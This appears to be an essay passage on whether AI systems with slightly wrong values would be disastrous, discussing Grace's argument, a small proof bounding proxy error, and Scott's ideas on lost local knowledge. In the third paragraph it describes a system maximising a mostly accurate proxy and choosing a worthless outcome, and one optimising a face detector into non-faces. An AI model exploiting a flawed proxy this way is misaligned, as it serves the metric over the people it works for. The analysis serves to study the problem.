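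Grace questions whether slightly wrong values would be disastrous. People already differ in what they value, and even one person might reach different conclusions after more thought, so "human values" cover a range. If an AI system's values fall within that range, Grace argues, people should expect a future no worse than if other humans were in charge. Showing that nobody can align AI perfectly isn't enough to predict doom, because nobody knows how close is close enough.

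A little mathematics supports this up to a point. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and U′(s) the value that a proxy gives it. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε. If s* is the best outcome and s′ is the one that the proxy ranks highest, then

$$U(s^*)-U(s')\le 2\varepsilon$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, a proxy that is never wrong by more than 2 points can cost people at most 4.

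The guarantee no longer holds if the proxy is nearly always right but badly wrong in one case. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes and the best is worth 90. The proxy scores 999 of them correctly but gives 100 to an outcome worth 0. Its average error is only 0.1 points, yet a system that searches for the highest score will choose the worthless outcome.

Grace compares values to faces. Leaving out the nose would ruin a picture of a face, but AI image generators hardly ever leave it out, because they learn from many examples. This is good evidence that AI can learn something complicated without making serious mistakes. But an image generator produces faces similar to those in its training data. If a system instead searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result may not look like a face. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate ordinary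 human choices than about systems that search hard for extreme results.

A loss can matter without being a catastrophe. The foresters who replaced mixed woodland with spruce had human values, well inside Grace's region, but the villagers still lost their grazing and firewood. Being no worse than rule by other people is a low standard, because some people rule badly.

Many of the state's simplifications also did more good than harm. Farrell notes that Scott admitted, somewhat grudgingly, that acceptable modern lives depend on them, and that few people, peasants included, want to go back. A city that really prevented 200 burglaries might likewise be right to accept some quieter evenings. To decide, its residents would need to know about both effects.

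Losing local knowledge differs from other losses because people use that knowledge to notice them. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, quotes Scott's claim that the destruction of *mētis*, or local knowledge, was not merely a by-product of economic progress. Scott thought that states and large corporations were bound to replace it with formulas that only the centre could read. Horning believes that AI companies have the same ambition, since they want customers to think that their systems make local knowledge unnecessary. Kommers and colleagues show that some researchers want the opposite, but the effect doesn't depend on motives, just as it didn't in the factory that replaced its experienced workers.

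The same could happen to the city's residents. After twenty years of frightening messages, those who grew up there might sincerely prefer to stay in. They would know that the streets used to be busy after dark only if older neighbours, or people in a city that never used the system, told them.
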